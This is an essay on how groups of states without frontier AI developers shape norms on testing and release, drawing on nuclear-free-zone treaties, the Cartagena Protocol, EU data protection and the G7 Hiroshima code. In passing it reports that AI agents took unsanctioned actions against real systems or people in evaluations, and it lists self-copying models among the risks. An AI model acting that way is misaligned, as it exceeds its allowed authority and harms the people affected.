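# How groups of states shape international norms on frontier AI

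## What counts as a norm, a coalition and a frontier model

A few private companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and much of the rest of the world uses them. The governments of countries such as Brazil and Kenya do not own these companies and cannot license them, yet their countries' banks, schools and ministries may come to depend on the models. Many of these governments therefore work in groups, either through standing organisations such as the European Union (EU) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or through looser alliances across regions. They try to settle how companies should test the models, when they should release them and what people may do with them. People disagree about how much these groups can achieve, partly because they use the terms "norm", "coalition" and "frontier model" loosely.

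### Norms and how they spread

A norm is a shared expectation of how states or companies should behave, whether or not a law enforces it. The best-known academic account, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Because a norm concerns what is appropriate, people who break one meet disapproval and usually feel they owe an explanation. Researchers can treat such explanations as evidence that the norm exists. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept land mines in South Korea but went to some trouble to justify them, which it would have had no reason to do if nobody had expected it to remove them. A norm can therefore exist while a powerful state breaks it. Similarly, a developer that makes excuses for skipping a safety test concedes that it should have run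 one, even though it leaves the model untested.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade the first governments to adopt the norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned in this way to protect the wounded in war, and the Red Cross gave him an organisation to work through. During the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm quickly, often without demand for it at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers or be well thought of. The last stage is internalisation, when people stop debating the norm, as most have with women's right to vote.

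Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before one-third of all states have adopted it. That would be about 65 of the United Nations' 193 members today. Their evidence comes mainly from two cases. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the more than eighty years from 1848 to 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines had the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 by that December.

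The one-third figure rests on two cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink call it a tentative hypothesis. They add that no one has yet explained why norms tip where they do. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many of its organisers with the suffrage campaign.

A head count also ignores which states are included. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. For land mines the critical states were the producers, which is why it mattered so much that France and Britain decided to back the ban in mid-1997. By this test, the critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China. Each is a home state, meaning a state where a developer has its headquarters and is directly subject to its law.

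A norm can spread without the support of every great power. The United States refused to join the mine ban, and the norm cascaded anyway. The political scientist Margarita Petrova even argues that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions spread partly because great powers opposed them. I would not rely heavily on the parallel with frontier AI, though.

A state that gives up land mines changes the conduct of its own army, but its endorsement of a norm on model testing has no effect inside a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou until the company or its home state goes along.

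### Kinds of rule and kinds of group

A rule is binding if breaking it has legal consequences. Guidance is advice from a public authority that a company may ignore without penalty. Breaking a voluntary promise damages only the reputation of whoever made it. The categories overlap in practice. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, for instance, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

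Most AI rules written so far by states without a frontier developer are not binding. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of nineteen countries and the EU in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They use "AI middle power" to mean a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market, a regulator or a regional leader. They sorted each provision by subject: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered all four subjects without any binding instrument. Because the study coded only texts, it cannot show whether companies in Japan treat official guidance as optional.

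The groups that write such rules include regional bodies and coalitions. A regional body is a standing organisation of states in one part of the world, such as the EU, ASEAN or the African Union. The EU is unusual because it can pass laws that apply directly in its member states. A coalition is a group of states that act together on an issue, whether or not they are neighbours or share an organisation. The G7, a group of rich democracies on three continents, acts as a coalition when it agrees a text on AI.

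Scholars also distinguish multilateralism from narrower forms of cooperation. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) defines multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct, through inclusive and routine dialogue. A "coalition of the willing" lacks that openness. AI diplomacy has grown both inside older organisations and in new forums devoted to it. Companies and campaigners often take part, but Natorski finds that states still set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide how to carry it out. This finding concerns diplomacy, and companies still hold the models after the talks end.

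### General-purpose and frontier models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level changes over time, which is awkward for lawmakers because they need a test that a company can apply before it finishes building a model. They have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

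The EU and California set different thresholds for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators applying the EU AI Act presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model is then classed as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities or reach of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps identify which models are general-purpose, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

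California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and makes it part of the definition of a frontier model. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning in that total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about twelve days and the Californian one in just under four months.

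South Korea has taken a similar approach to California. A September 2025 version of the decree for its AI Basic Act set 10^26 operations as the threshold for "high-performance" AI, which must meet safety requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

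Compute thresholds are a proxy for capability, and they become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A model above the EU threshold may therefore no longer be a frontier model. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 2027, but the reviewing department can only recommend changes.

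### Who builds frontier models

At the end of 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Schwab and colleagues found that no developer headquartered outside the United States and China had passed 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest, but both fell short according to outside estimates. For many models, only estimates are available because the largest developers have stopped publishing the details.

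Broader counts show the same concentration. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a hand-picked list of notable models that includes influential work well behind the frontier. For 2025, the list has 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from all of Europe. Companies made more than 90 percent of them, and universities alone made one. The gap between the United States and China and everyone else is even wider in training compute. The two countries have nearly all of it in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which draws on the same underlying database.

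The Chinese developers also matter because several of them publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a norm on releasing such models can only work before release.

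### Testing, release and use

A testing norm concerns what a developer must find out about a model. The clearest example is the EU AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that imposes such a binding duty on model developers.

Release norms govern when, to whom and on what conditions a developer releases a model. In California, frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They do not need anyone's permission to deploy. A stricter norm might call for staged release, in which selected users get a model first and the public gets it later, if at all.

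Norms on use apply to whoever uses a model. The EU bans social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, among other practices listed in the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. States without a developer find these norms the easiest to enforce, since the user is often on their own territory. Their prohibitions reflect this. Those that Schwab and colleagues collected target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The drawback is that enforcement against a harmful use generally starts after someone has attempted it.

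### Four routes to a company abroad

States can shape norms most directly by setting conditions on market access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company can meet such conditions everywhere, meet them only in that market, or keep its model out. The Brussels effect occurs when companies follow the strict standard everywhere because that is cheaper than following two.

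Whether AI companies follow EU rules outside Europe depends on what they must do to comply. Schwab and colleagues give arguments on both sides. European privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, and keeping a second, laxer system for other markets then made little sense. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell one model worldwide and provide the full documentation only in Europe. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would be expensive. The two arguments are compatible, because a company can limit documentation to Europe much more easily than it can limit changes to how it trains or safeguards a model.

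A second route is through declarations. A small group agrees on a text, then takes it to larger forums until it becomes the expected standard, much as in a norm cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink note that writing a norm into international rules helps because it makes clear what counts as a violation. In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima Process produced the first multilateral text to specifically address the most advanced AI systems, and sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the Schwab study now belong to its wider group of "Friends". But states can easily sign a text without changing what any developer does.

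States can also pool their testing skill. Few governments can afford enough specialists to examine a frontier model alone, but several together may learn things that a developer has missed or would rather not publicise. One government body, the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed in July 2026 nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. However, almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacks the power to act on its findings, and a tester without legal powers needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model.

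The last route is control of inputs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML. A government that can stop those exports has leverage over developers that no declaration provides. But very few governments can do this, and it would hurt their own most valuable firms. Withholding chips can also slow a developer down, but getting it to run a particular safety test would require a deal that offers chips in return. Taiwan's share of this leverage may shrink, too, since TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025.

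## Three earlier cases of rule-making by groups of states, 1967 to 2018

Governments tried versions of these routes with other technologies before frontier AI existed. Latin American states negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons in their region when only five countries, all outside it, had such weapons. Importing countries, led by African negotiators, won a right to refuse genetically engineered seeds from a few private companies. European governments wrote rules on personal data that American internet companies came to follow, though not fully or everywhere.

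### Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone

In 1967 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons, but Latin American governments had learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that an outside power could bring them into the region. Mexico's president, Adolfo López Mateos, proposed a regional ban, and the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles promoted it through years of talks. States began signing the Treaty of Tlatelolco on 14 February 1967. By the end of that year 21 had signed, according to a paper for the 1995 Review and Extension Conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They included Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes.

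A member may not make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, or let anyone else store or deploy them on its territory. OPANAL, the agency that the members set up to run the treaty, gives the current text in *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002). However, Article 18 still allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours. Most members thought that the treaty's other articles ruled out such explosions, but Argentina and Brazil insisted for many years on the right to conduct them.

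A ban among Latin American states could not bind the United States or the Soviet Union, so the negotiators attached two protocols for states outside the region. Under Protocol I, the states that controlled territory inside the zone (the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands) agree to keep those territories free of nuclear weapons. Under Protocol II, the nuclear powers promise to respect the zone, not to help anyone break the treaty, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

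All five nuclear powers ratified Protocol II, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* confirms. Britain was the first, in 1969, and the Soviet Union the last, in 1979. Protocol I took longer. It entered into force for the United States on 23 November 1981, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Additional Protocol I to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), and France did not join until 1992. The treaty does not allow reservations, so several powers attached statements of interpretation. The United States, for example, declared that a member would breach its treaty obligations if it attacked with a nuclear power's help.

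The nuclear powers gave up little by making these promises. None of them had plans to station weapons in Latin America after 1962, the zone excludes the continental United States and its waters, and the treaty does not mention ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons through the region.

The treaty's entry-into-force rule let willing states be bound without waiting for the others. By default, the treaty would take effect only after every eligible state in the region had ratified it, every outside state with territory there had ratified Protocol I and every nuclear power had ratified Protocol II. Members also had to conclude agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Under these conditions, a single holdout could have blocked the treaty. But each state could waive some or all of them for itself, and a state that waived them all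 was bound as soon as it filed the declaration. Eleven states had done so by 25 April 1969, which the Federation of American Scientists treats as the date of entry into force. Without the waiver, the treaty could not have taken effect before October 2002, when Cuba ratified it.

The same rule let cautious governments look more committed than they were. Brazil ratified in January 1968 but did not waive the treaty's conditions for entry into force, so the treaty did not bind it until 30 May 1994, according to the Dutch government's treaty records. Chile ratified in 1974 and became bound twenty years later. A count of ratifications in 1980 would have included both countries, although the treaty bound neither at the time.

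Members must begin negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of ratifying. Twice a year they report that nothing prohibited has happened on their territory. A member that suspects another of a violation can have OPANAL's secretary general ask for an explanation if OPANAL's five-member Council agrees. The Council can then ask the IAEA for a special inspection. The members can report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, but they have no penalties of their own.

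Under the 1967 version of the treaty, the Council itself could arrange an inspection when one member suspected another. Argentina and Brazil had enrichment plants that international inspectors did not see, and they worried about their industrial secrets. In 1992 the members amended the treaty so that only the IAEA carries out special inspections. They also agreed to keep each state's reports confidential unless that state consents to disclosure.

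These amendments made it easier for Argentina and Brazil to join, but the larger change had happened between the two countries. Both had returned to civilian rule by 1985. In 1986 they agreed to share information about nuclear accidents, and in July 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect each other's nuclear materials. Argentina ratified the treaty in January 1994, and Brazil waived the remaining conditions that May. The Spanish-language study *El Tratado de Tlatelolco* credits OPANAL with making the norm against nuclear weapons more legitimate in the region, and ABACC with giving the rapprochement a formal framework. The dates suggest that the two neighbours settled their rivalry first and that the treaty did not cause the change. Still, because the treaty was already open when they were ready, the two governments could turn a bilateral understanding into a promise to the whole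 region without negotiating a new text.

Cuba had long objected to US policy and to the US base at Guantánamo, and signed only in March 1995. By 2000, all 33 states in the region had signed and 32 were full members (United Nations, 2000). Cuba became the last full member in 2002, and no Latin American state has built a nuclear weapon.

### The Bangkok Treaty's missing signatures

Southeast Asian governments tried the same design with a worse result. The ten countries that now form the core of ASEAN signed the Bangkok Treaty on 15 December 1995, and it entered into force in March 1997. They gave up nuclear weapons and attached a protocol for the same five powers to sign. None of the five had done so by September 2026, according to Wijaya (2026), a student commentary from Universitas Indonesia. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* describes the zone as the only one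 without a signature from any of the five.

The protocol requires more of outsiders than the Latin American one. NTI's *Bangkok Treaty*, a profile by an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, identifies two additions. The zone covers the members' continental shelves and their exclusive economic zones, which can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast. The nuclear powers would also have to promise not to use nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, even against a country outside the treaty. If the United States signed, its submarines in those waters could not lawfully fire nuclear weapons at targets elsewhere. The nuclear powers also complain that the boundaries of the maritime zones in the South China Sea are unsettled, so they cannot know what they would be signing.

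It is less clear which states are blocking the protocol. NTI mainly blames American and French objections, while ASEAN's paper cites reservations by Russia, France and Britain.

ASEAN made matters worse by treating the five signatures as a package. It had scheduled a signing in Phnom Penh for July 2012. China was ready to sign, with a separate memorandum on its South China Sea claims, but the other four had reservations, so ASEAN postponed the signing for all five. In July 2023 its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting one power sign alone if it first confirmed in writing that it would make no reservations. Malaysia's foreign minister said in July 2025 that China and Russia had agreed to sign and that the United States was reviewing the treaty, according to Bernama's *China, Russia to Sign SEANWFZ Treaty, United States Reviewing* (2025). At their May 2026 summit, ASEAN's leaders were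 still inviting any willing power to sign (ASEAN, 2026).

The treaty binds its own members, none of which has nuclear weapons, but in three decades ASEAN has not obtained any promise from the states that have them.

The African Treaty of Pelindaba had no waiver like the Latin American one, so it could not take effect until 28 states had ratified it. African states signed it in April 1996, and the 28th ratification came in July 2009. The Central Asian treaty needed ratification by all five of its states, which was workable in such a small group and took less than three years, from September 2006 to March 2009.

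### The Cartagena Protocol and modified crops

Unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to states able to sign treaties about them, genetically modified crops belonged to companies. Monsanto, an American firm, and a few competitors developed most of the varieties that farmers began planting widely in 1996. Farmers in the United States, Argentina and Canada grew nearly all of these crops and exported much of the harvest. Many importing countries had no law on modified crops and few scientists who could assess them. Their governments worried that modified plants would cross with local varieties, and that nobody would pay for the damage.

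The talks took place under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service for environmental talks, lists five groups: the European Union, the Central and Eastern European countries, a Compromise Group that included Japan and Switzerland, and two opposing groups, the Like-Minded Group and the Miami Group. The Like-Minded Group consisted of most developing countries. Its spokesman was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, an Ethiopian scientist who also led the African negotiators, and African governments had proposed some of the strictest drafts. The Miami Group consisted of six exporters: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. It first met in Miami in the summer of 1998, and the law article *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000) considers its formation the most important strategic development of the negotiations.

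The six countries of the Miami Group then held up the much larger Like-Minded Group, which GRAIN, a campaign group for small farmers, puts at 130 states. GRAIN adds that the Miami Group's position closely matched that of a coalition of 2,200 companies lobbying at the talks. When ministers and diplomats met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, they failed to agree. According to the Third World Network, which campaigned on the developing countries' side, they still disputed which organisms the protocol would cover, which of those would need an importer's consent, and whether trade agreements would take priority. European governments moved closer to the Like-Minded Group during 1999 as their voters turned against genetically modified food. The delegates adopted the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

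*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, adopted under the Convention on Biological Diversity, relies mainly on advance informed agreement. Before first shipping a living modified organism that will go into the environment, such as seed, an exporter must send the importing country a written notice describing it. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent. It bases its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. It may also refuse or restrict the shipment when scientists are uncertain about the harm, a precautionary rule that the protocol traces to the Rio Declaration of 1992. Governments post their decisions and laws in a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, so that a small ministry can see what others have found.

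The exporters won an important exception. The United States had wanted prior agreement for seed only, according to SourceWatch's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, and the protocol comes close to that. Grain for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade, does not need advance informed agreement. A government that approves such a crop at home must report it to the Clearing-House within 15 days, and importers can then apply their own laws. Liability was one of the most controversial subjects, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Negotiation history of the Supplementary Protocol*, and the negotiators postponed it. The protocol only obliges members to start working on liability rules and to try to finish within four years. The members agreed on rules in 2010, which took effect in 2018.

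The protocol entered into force on 11 September 2003 without the United States. President Clinton had signed the parent convention in 1993, but the Senate never ratified it, and only members of the convention can join the protocol. The protocol therefore could not bind the United States, although American diplomats had shaped its text. Of the Miami Group, only Uruguay later joined. American exporters still have to deal with the protocol when they ship to a member, because members must apply its aims to trade with non-members too and can do so at the border.

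A 2006 ruling by a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel made clearer how far states could rely on that power in a trade dispute. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving modified crops. The panel agreed that the EU had run an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed its decisions. It also found that national bans in six EU countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The EU relied partly on the Cartagena Protocol to defend itself, but the panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account because some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined it.

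The ruling was narrow. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, and it left in place the EU's requirement that each crop obtain approval first. The ruling also had little effect on what European farmers grew. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

Monsanto's modified wheat faced a different kind of pressure, from buyers abroad. The company had bred a spring wheat that survived its herbicide Roundup, and had applied for approval in the United States and Canada. It shelved the plan on 10 May 2004. Millers in Japan and Europe had made clear that they did not want the wheat, and many North American farmers feared losing those customers. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold most of western Canada's wheat abroad, had asked Monsanto the year before to withdraw its application.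 Monsanto also said the product had become less attractive because farmers were planting less spring wheat.

The protocol had little to do with this. It had been in force for only eight months, and wheat for milling fell under its exception for food and processing. Foreign buyers had more influence because elevators, trains and ships mix grain from thousands of farms. If a few farmers grew the modified wheat, traces could turn up in everyone's exports, and a Japanese miller might refuse the whole supply. Farmers who had no interest in the product therefore had good reason to oppose it. Argentina acted on the same worry in 2020, when it approved a drought-tolerant modified wheat on condition that Brazil, its largest customer, approve imports first. Brazil did so in 2021.

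Importers had less success with soybeans, mostly because the crop spread before governments had decided what to do about it. In the late 1990s farmers in southern Brazil planted unauthorised modified soybeans smuggled in from Argentina. They could save seed from one harvest for the next. By 2003 so much of the southern crop was modified that the government legalised its sale, at first temporarily.

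### European data protection

In the 1970s, European offices began storing files about people on computers made mostly by American companies. American companies later ran the search engines and social networks too. European governments wanted people to keep some control over records about them, including records that left the country, but did not want to stop anyone from using the technology.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature on 28 January 1981. It was the first binding international treaty on data protection. Members have to ensure that organisations collect personal data fairly, keep it accurate and secure, use it only for stated purposes, and let people see and correct their records. Each member must first pass its own law, because the treaty does not apply to companies directly. In return, members may not block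 data transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone. States outside Europe can also join, and Uruguay became the first in 2013.

Convention 108 gave governments common principles but gave outsiders no strong reason to adopt them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave them a reason. With some exceptions, it let companies send personal data to a country outside the EU only if that country protected the data adequately. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive on 25 May 2018, keeps this rule.

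In an adequacy decision, the European Commission certifies that a foreign country adequately protects personal data. Its officials examine the country's privacy law, whether an independent regulator enforces it, and how much access the police and intelligence services have to the data. They should also consider whether the country has joined Convention 108. European data protection authorities give an opinion, a committee of member states votes, and the Commission then adopts the decision and reviews it at least every four years. With a decision in place, companies can send data to that country almost as if it were in the EU. Without one, they need special contracts or another legal basis for each kind of transfer. Argentina obtained a decision in 2003, Uruguay and New Zealand in 2012, and Japan in 2019.

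The United States has never passed a general federal privacy law, so it needed another arrangement. Under the Safe Harbour deal of 2000, American companies could volunteer to follow a set of privacy principles. If a company publicly promised to follow them and broke the promise, the Federal Trade Commission could punish it for deceiving consumers. The deal's weakness was the American government's access to the data. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour. The court held that adequate protection had to be essentially equivalent to the EU's own. In 2020 it struck down the replacement. The United States then set new limits on surveillance and created a body to hear European complaints, and the European Commission approved a third arrangement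 in 2023.

The GDPR also applies directly to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023 over data transfers to the United States.

Companies can respond to such a law by applying it only to Europeans. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, set out to explain why they often go further and apply EU standards everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, built on what the political scientist David Vogel had called the California effect, in which trade pushes standards up towards those of a strict and important market, as Sinopoli and Purnhagen (2017) describe. In her account, EU standards become global without any treaty when five conditions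 hold:

- The market is large enough that companies will not abandon it.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules. A large market with lax rules has nothing to export.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave for a more lenient country.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to run separate versions of a product or practice for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

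The first three conditions concern the regulator and the last two concern what it regulates, so the EU can have worldwide influence over chemicals and very little over finance. Other governments may then copy the EU's law, partly because their own exporters already follow it and want domestic competitors to follow it too. Maria Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls an everyday example of the process from her work as a consultant, when she regularly travelled to Japan to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation.

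Privacy law meets the first four conditions fairly well, so its reach depends mostly on the fifth. Companies responded to the GDPR in different ways. Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them under the GDPR. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. Databases may be expensive to split, but companies can still vary their contracts and websites by a user's location.

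In a 2022 study, the economist Christian Peukert and colleagues measured the effect by following more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR applied and six months after. They counted how often each site connected its visitors to outside technology firms, for instance to place advertisements or measure traffic. Websites cut these connections substantially, including those that the GDPR did not legally cover. An unwelcome side effect was that Google lost less business than its smaller rivals and gained market share.

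Governments also followed the European rules. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 132 countries with data privacy laws by the end of 2018, and many of these laws resemble the European ones. Most of them are older than the GDPR and drew on Convention 108 or the 1995 directive, so the count is limited evidence of the GDPR's influence. Even an adequacy decision does not always bring all of a country's practice into line with EU rules. To obtain its decision, Japan adopted supplementary rules that protect data arriving from the EU more strictly than the data of its own citizens.

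Scholars and think tanks disagree about how long the EU's influence will last. In her 2012 article, Bradford argued that markets, other states and international institutions could do little to constrain it. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* warns that EU lawmakers have become over-confident and may lose influence by writing poor rules. *The Brussels Effect*, a review from the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, says Bradford herself concedes that the EU's power to set norms on democracy and human rights is shrinking. The evidence from privacy suggests that the EU changes what global companies do mainly when splitting a product by market costs more than complying.

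### What carries over to frontier models

The waiver in the Tlatelolco treaty would be easy to reuse for AI. A group of states could agree on conditions for testing frontier models and apply them among themselves at once, leaving the text open for the United States or China to join when their politics changed. However, Argentina took almost 27 years to join the Tlatelolco treaty, and if an AI norm took that long to take hold, the models it was meant for would no longer be in use.

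The treaty's central bargain is harder to copy. Latin American states gave up weapons that some could have built, and the nuclear powers agreed to leave the region alone. Kenya has no frontier model to give up, and a model running in a data centre in Virginia can harm people in Nairobi without anyone stationing anything in Kenya. The treaty is a closer parallel for autonomous weapons, which states themselves deploy. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent to Protocol II would be a promise by developers and their home states about how they treat a region's users. They could agree, for instance, to test safeguards in the main local languages and report serious incidents to the region's authorities. ASEAN's experience suggests that a region should keep such requests modest and accept the first company or state willing to sign.

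Nuclear inspection depends on tracking uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to produce and which inspectors can measure. An AI model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Chips and data centres are easier to find and count, but most of those that matter for frontier AI are in the United States and China, where a regional inspectorate would have no right of entry.

Cartagena is the closest of the three cases to frontier AI, because companies held the technology and the most important home state stayed outside the protocol. Its division of labour would suit frontier AI well. The company supplies the evidence and pays for the risk assessment, a small country may refuse while the science is uncertain, and governments share what they learn. But the protocol relies on controlling what crosses a border. A government could impose similar conditions on a developer that sells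 access to banks and ministries, since the developer needs contracts and payments there. It would have much less control over published weights, which can spread as the smuggled soybeans did. A review that took the full 270 days could also end after similar capabilities had become free to download, since the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about three months on Raschka's measure.

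Governments also should not expect many repeats of the Monsanto wheat case. Buyers in Japan had influence over farmers in North Dakota because grain gets mixed, which does not happen with access to an AI model. If Indonesian banks refuse a model, the developer loses only those banks, and its customers in Texas have no reason to complain. AI buyers would have to coordinate deliberately to gain the influence that wheat buyers had because of how the grain trade works.

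A group could borrow the idea of adequacy from data protection and accept a model that has passed its home state's tests if those tests were essentially equivalent to the group's own. Safe Harbour may be even more useful to states with little market power, because it let a company's own government punish the company for breaking a public promise. But it works only as long as that government wants to enforce the promise, and the Schrems cases show how badly it can fail when the government's own conduct is part of the problem.

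A group of states needs more than a large market to match the EU's influence. ASEAN has about 700 million people by its own count, far more than the EU, but it has no common regulator that can examine a product, fine a foreign company or close the regional market to it. A company that ignores ASEAN's guidance on AI therefore risks at most the reaction of individual governments, each of which controls access to a much smaller market. Even a group with such a regulator would face the question of divisibility, meaning whether companies can follow its rules in its market and different rules elsewhere. For AI models, the answer is disputed.

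## From common AI principles to rival groupings, 2019 to 2026

Governments agreed on AI principles well before they began to disagree about frontier models. Between 2019 and 2021, nearly every state, including China and Russia, endorsed at least one set of principles. By late 2026, the United States and China were each recruiting countries into their own grouping, and smaller states were joining one or, in Kazakhstan's case, both.

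### Principles that nearly everyone accepted

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental AI principles in May 2019. Its 36 members and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, agreed that AI should benefit people, respect human rights, and be transparent and safe, and that whoever builds or runs a system should be accountable for it. The principles are not binding and are meant for any organisation that plays an active part in an AI system, from Google to a hospital using a diagnostic tool. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

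A still wider group of states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021: all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The United States was not a member at the time. Under the recommendation, governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems and should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted it but did not dismantle its own surveillance system.

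Natorski finds three recurring ideas in the texts that states have agreed on in the UN, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. A government gives up nothing by agreeing with any of these, which helps explain why so many signed the early lists of AI principles. The same principles applied to a spam filter and to the most powerful model in the world, which became hard to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

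### The Hiroshima code

The G7's leaders started the Hiroshima Process at their summit in May 2023 and published a code of conduct on 30 October. It covers only the most advanced systems but sets no compute threshold, so a company has to decide for itself whether the code applies to its model.

The code lists eleven actions for developers. The first, which matters most for testing, is to look for dangers before and during deployment, using both internal and independent outside tests. These dangers include help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Developers should also publish what each significant new model can and cannot do, protect its weights from theft and share information about incidents. They should not release systems that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights, but the code has no procedure for deciding when a risk is substantial.

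At first, nobody could tell whether companies were following the code, so the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. A company answers a questionnaire in seven parts, on subjects such as how it identifies risks and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations filed in the first round that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A ministry in Chile can now compare how OpenAI and Google describe their testing, but the OECD does not verify the answers.

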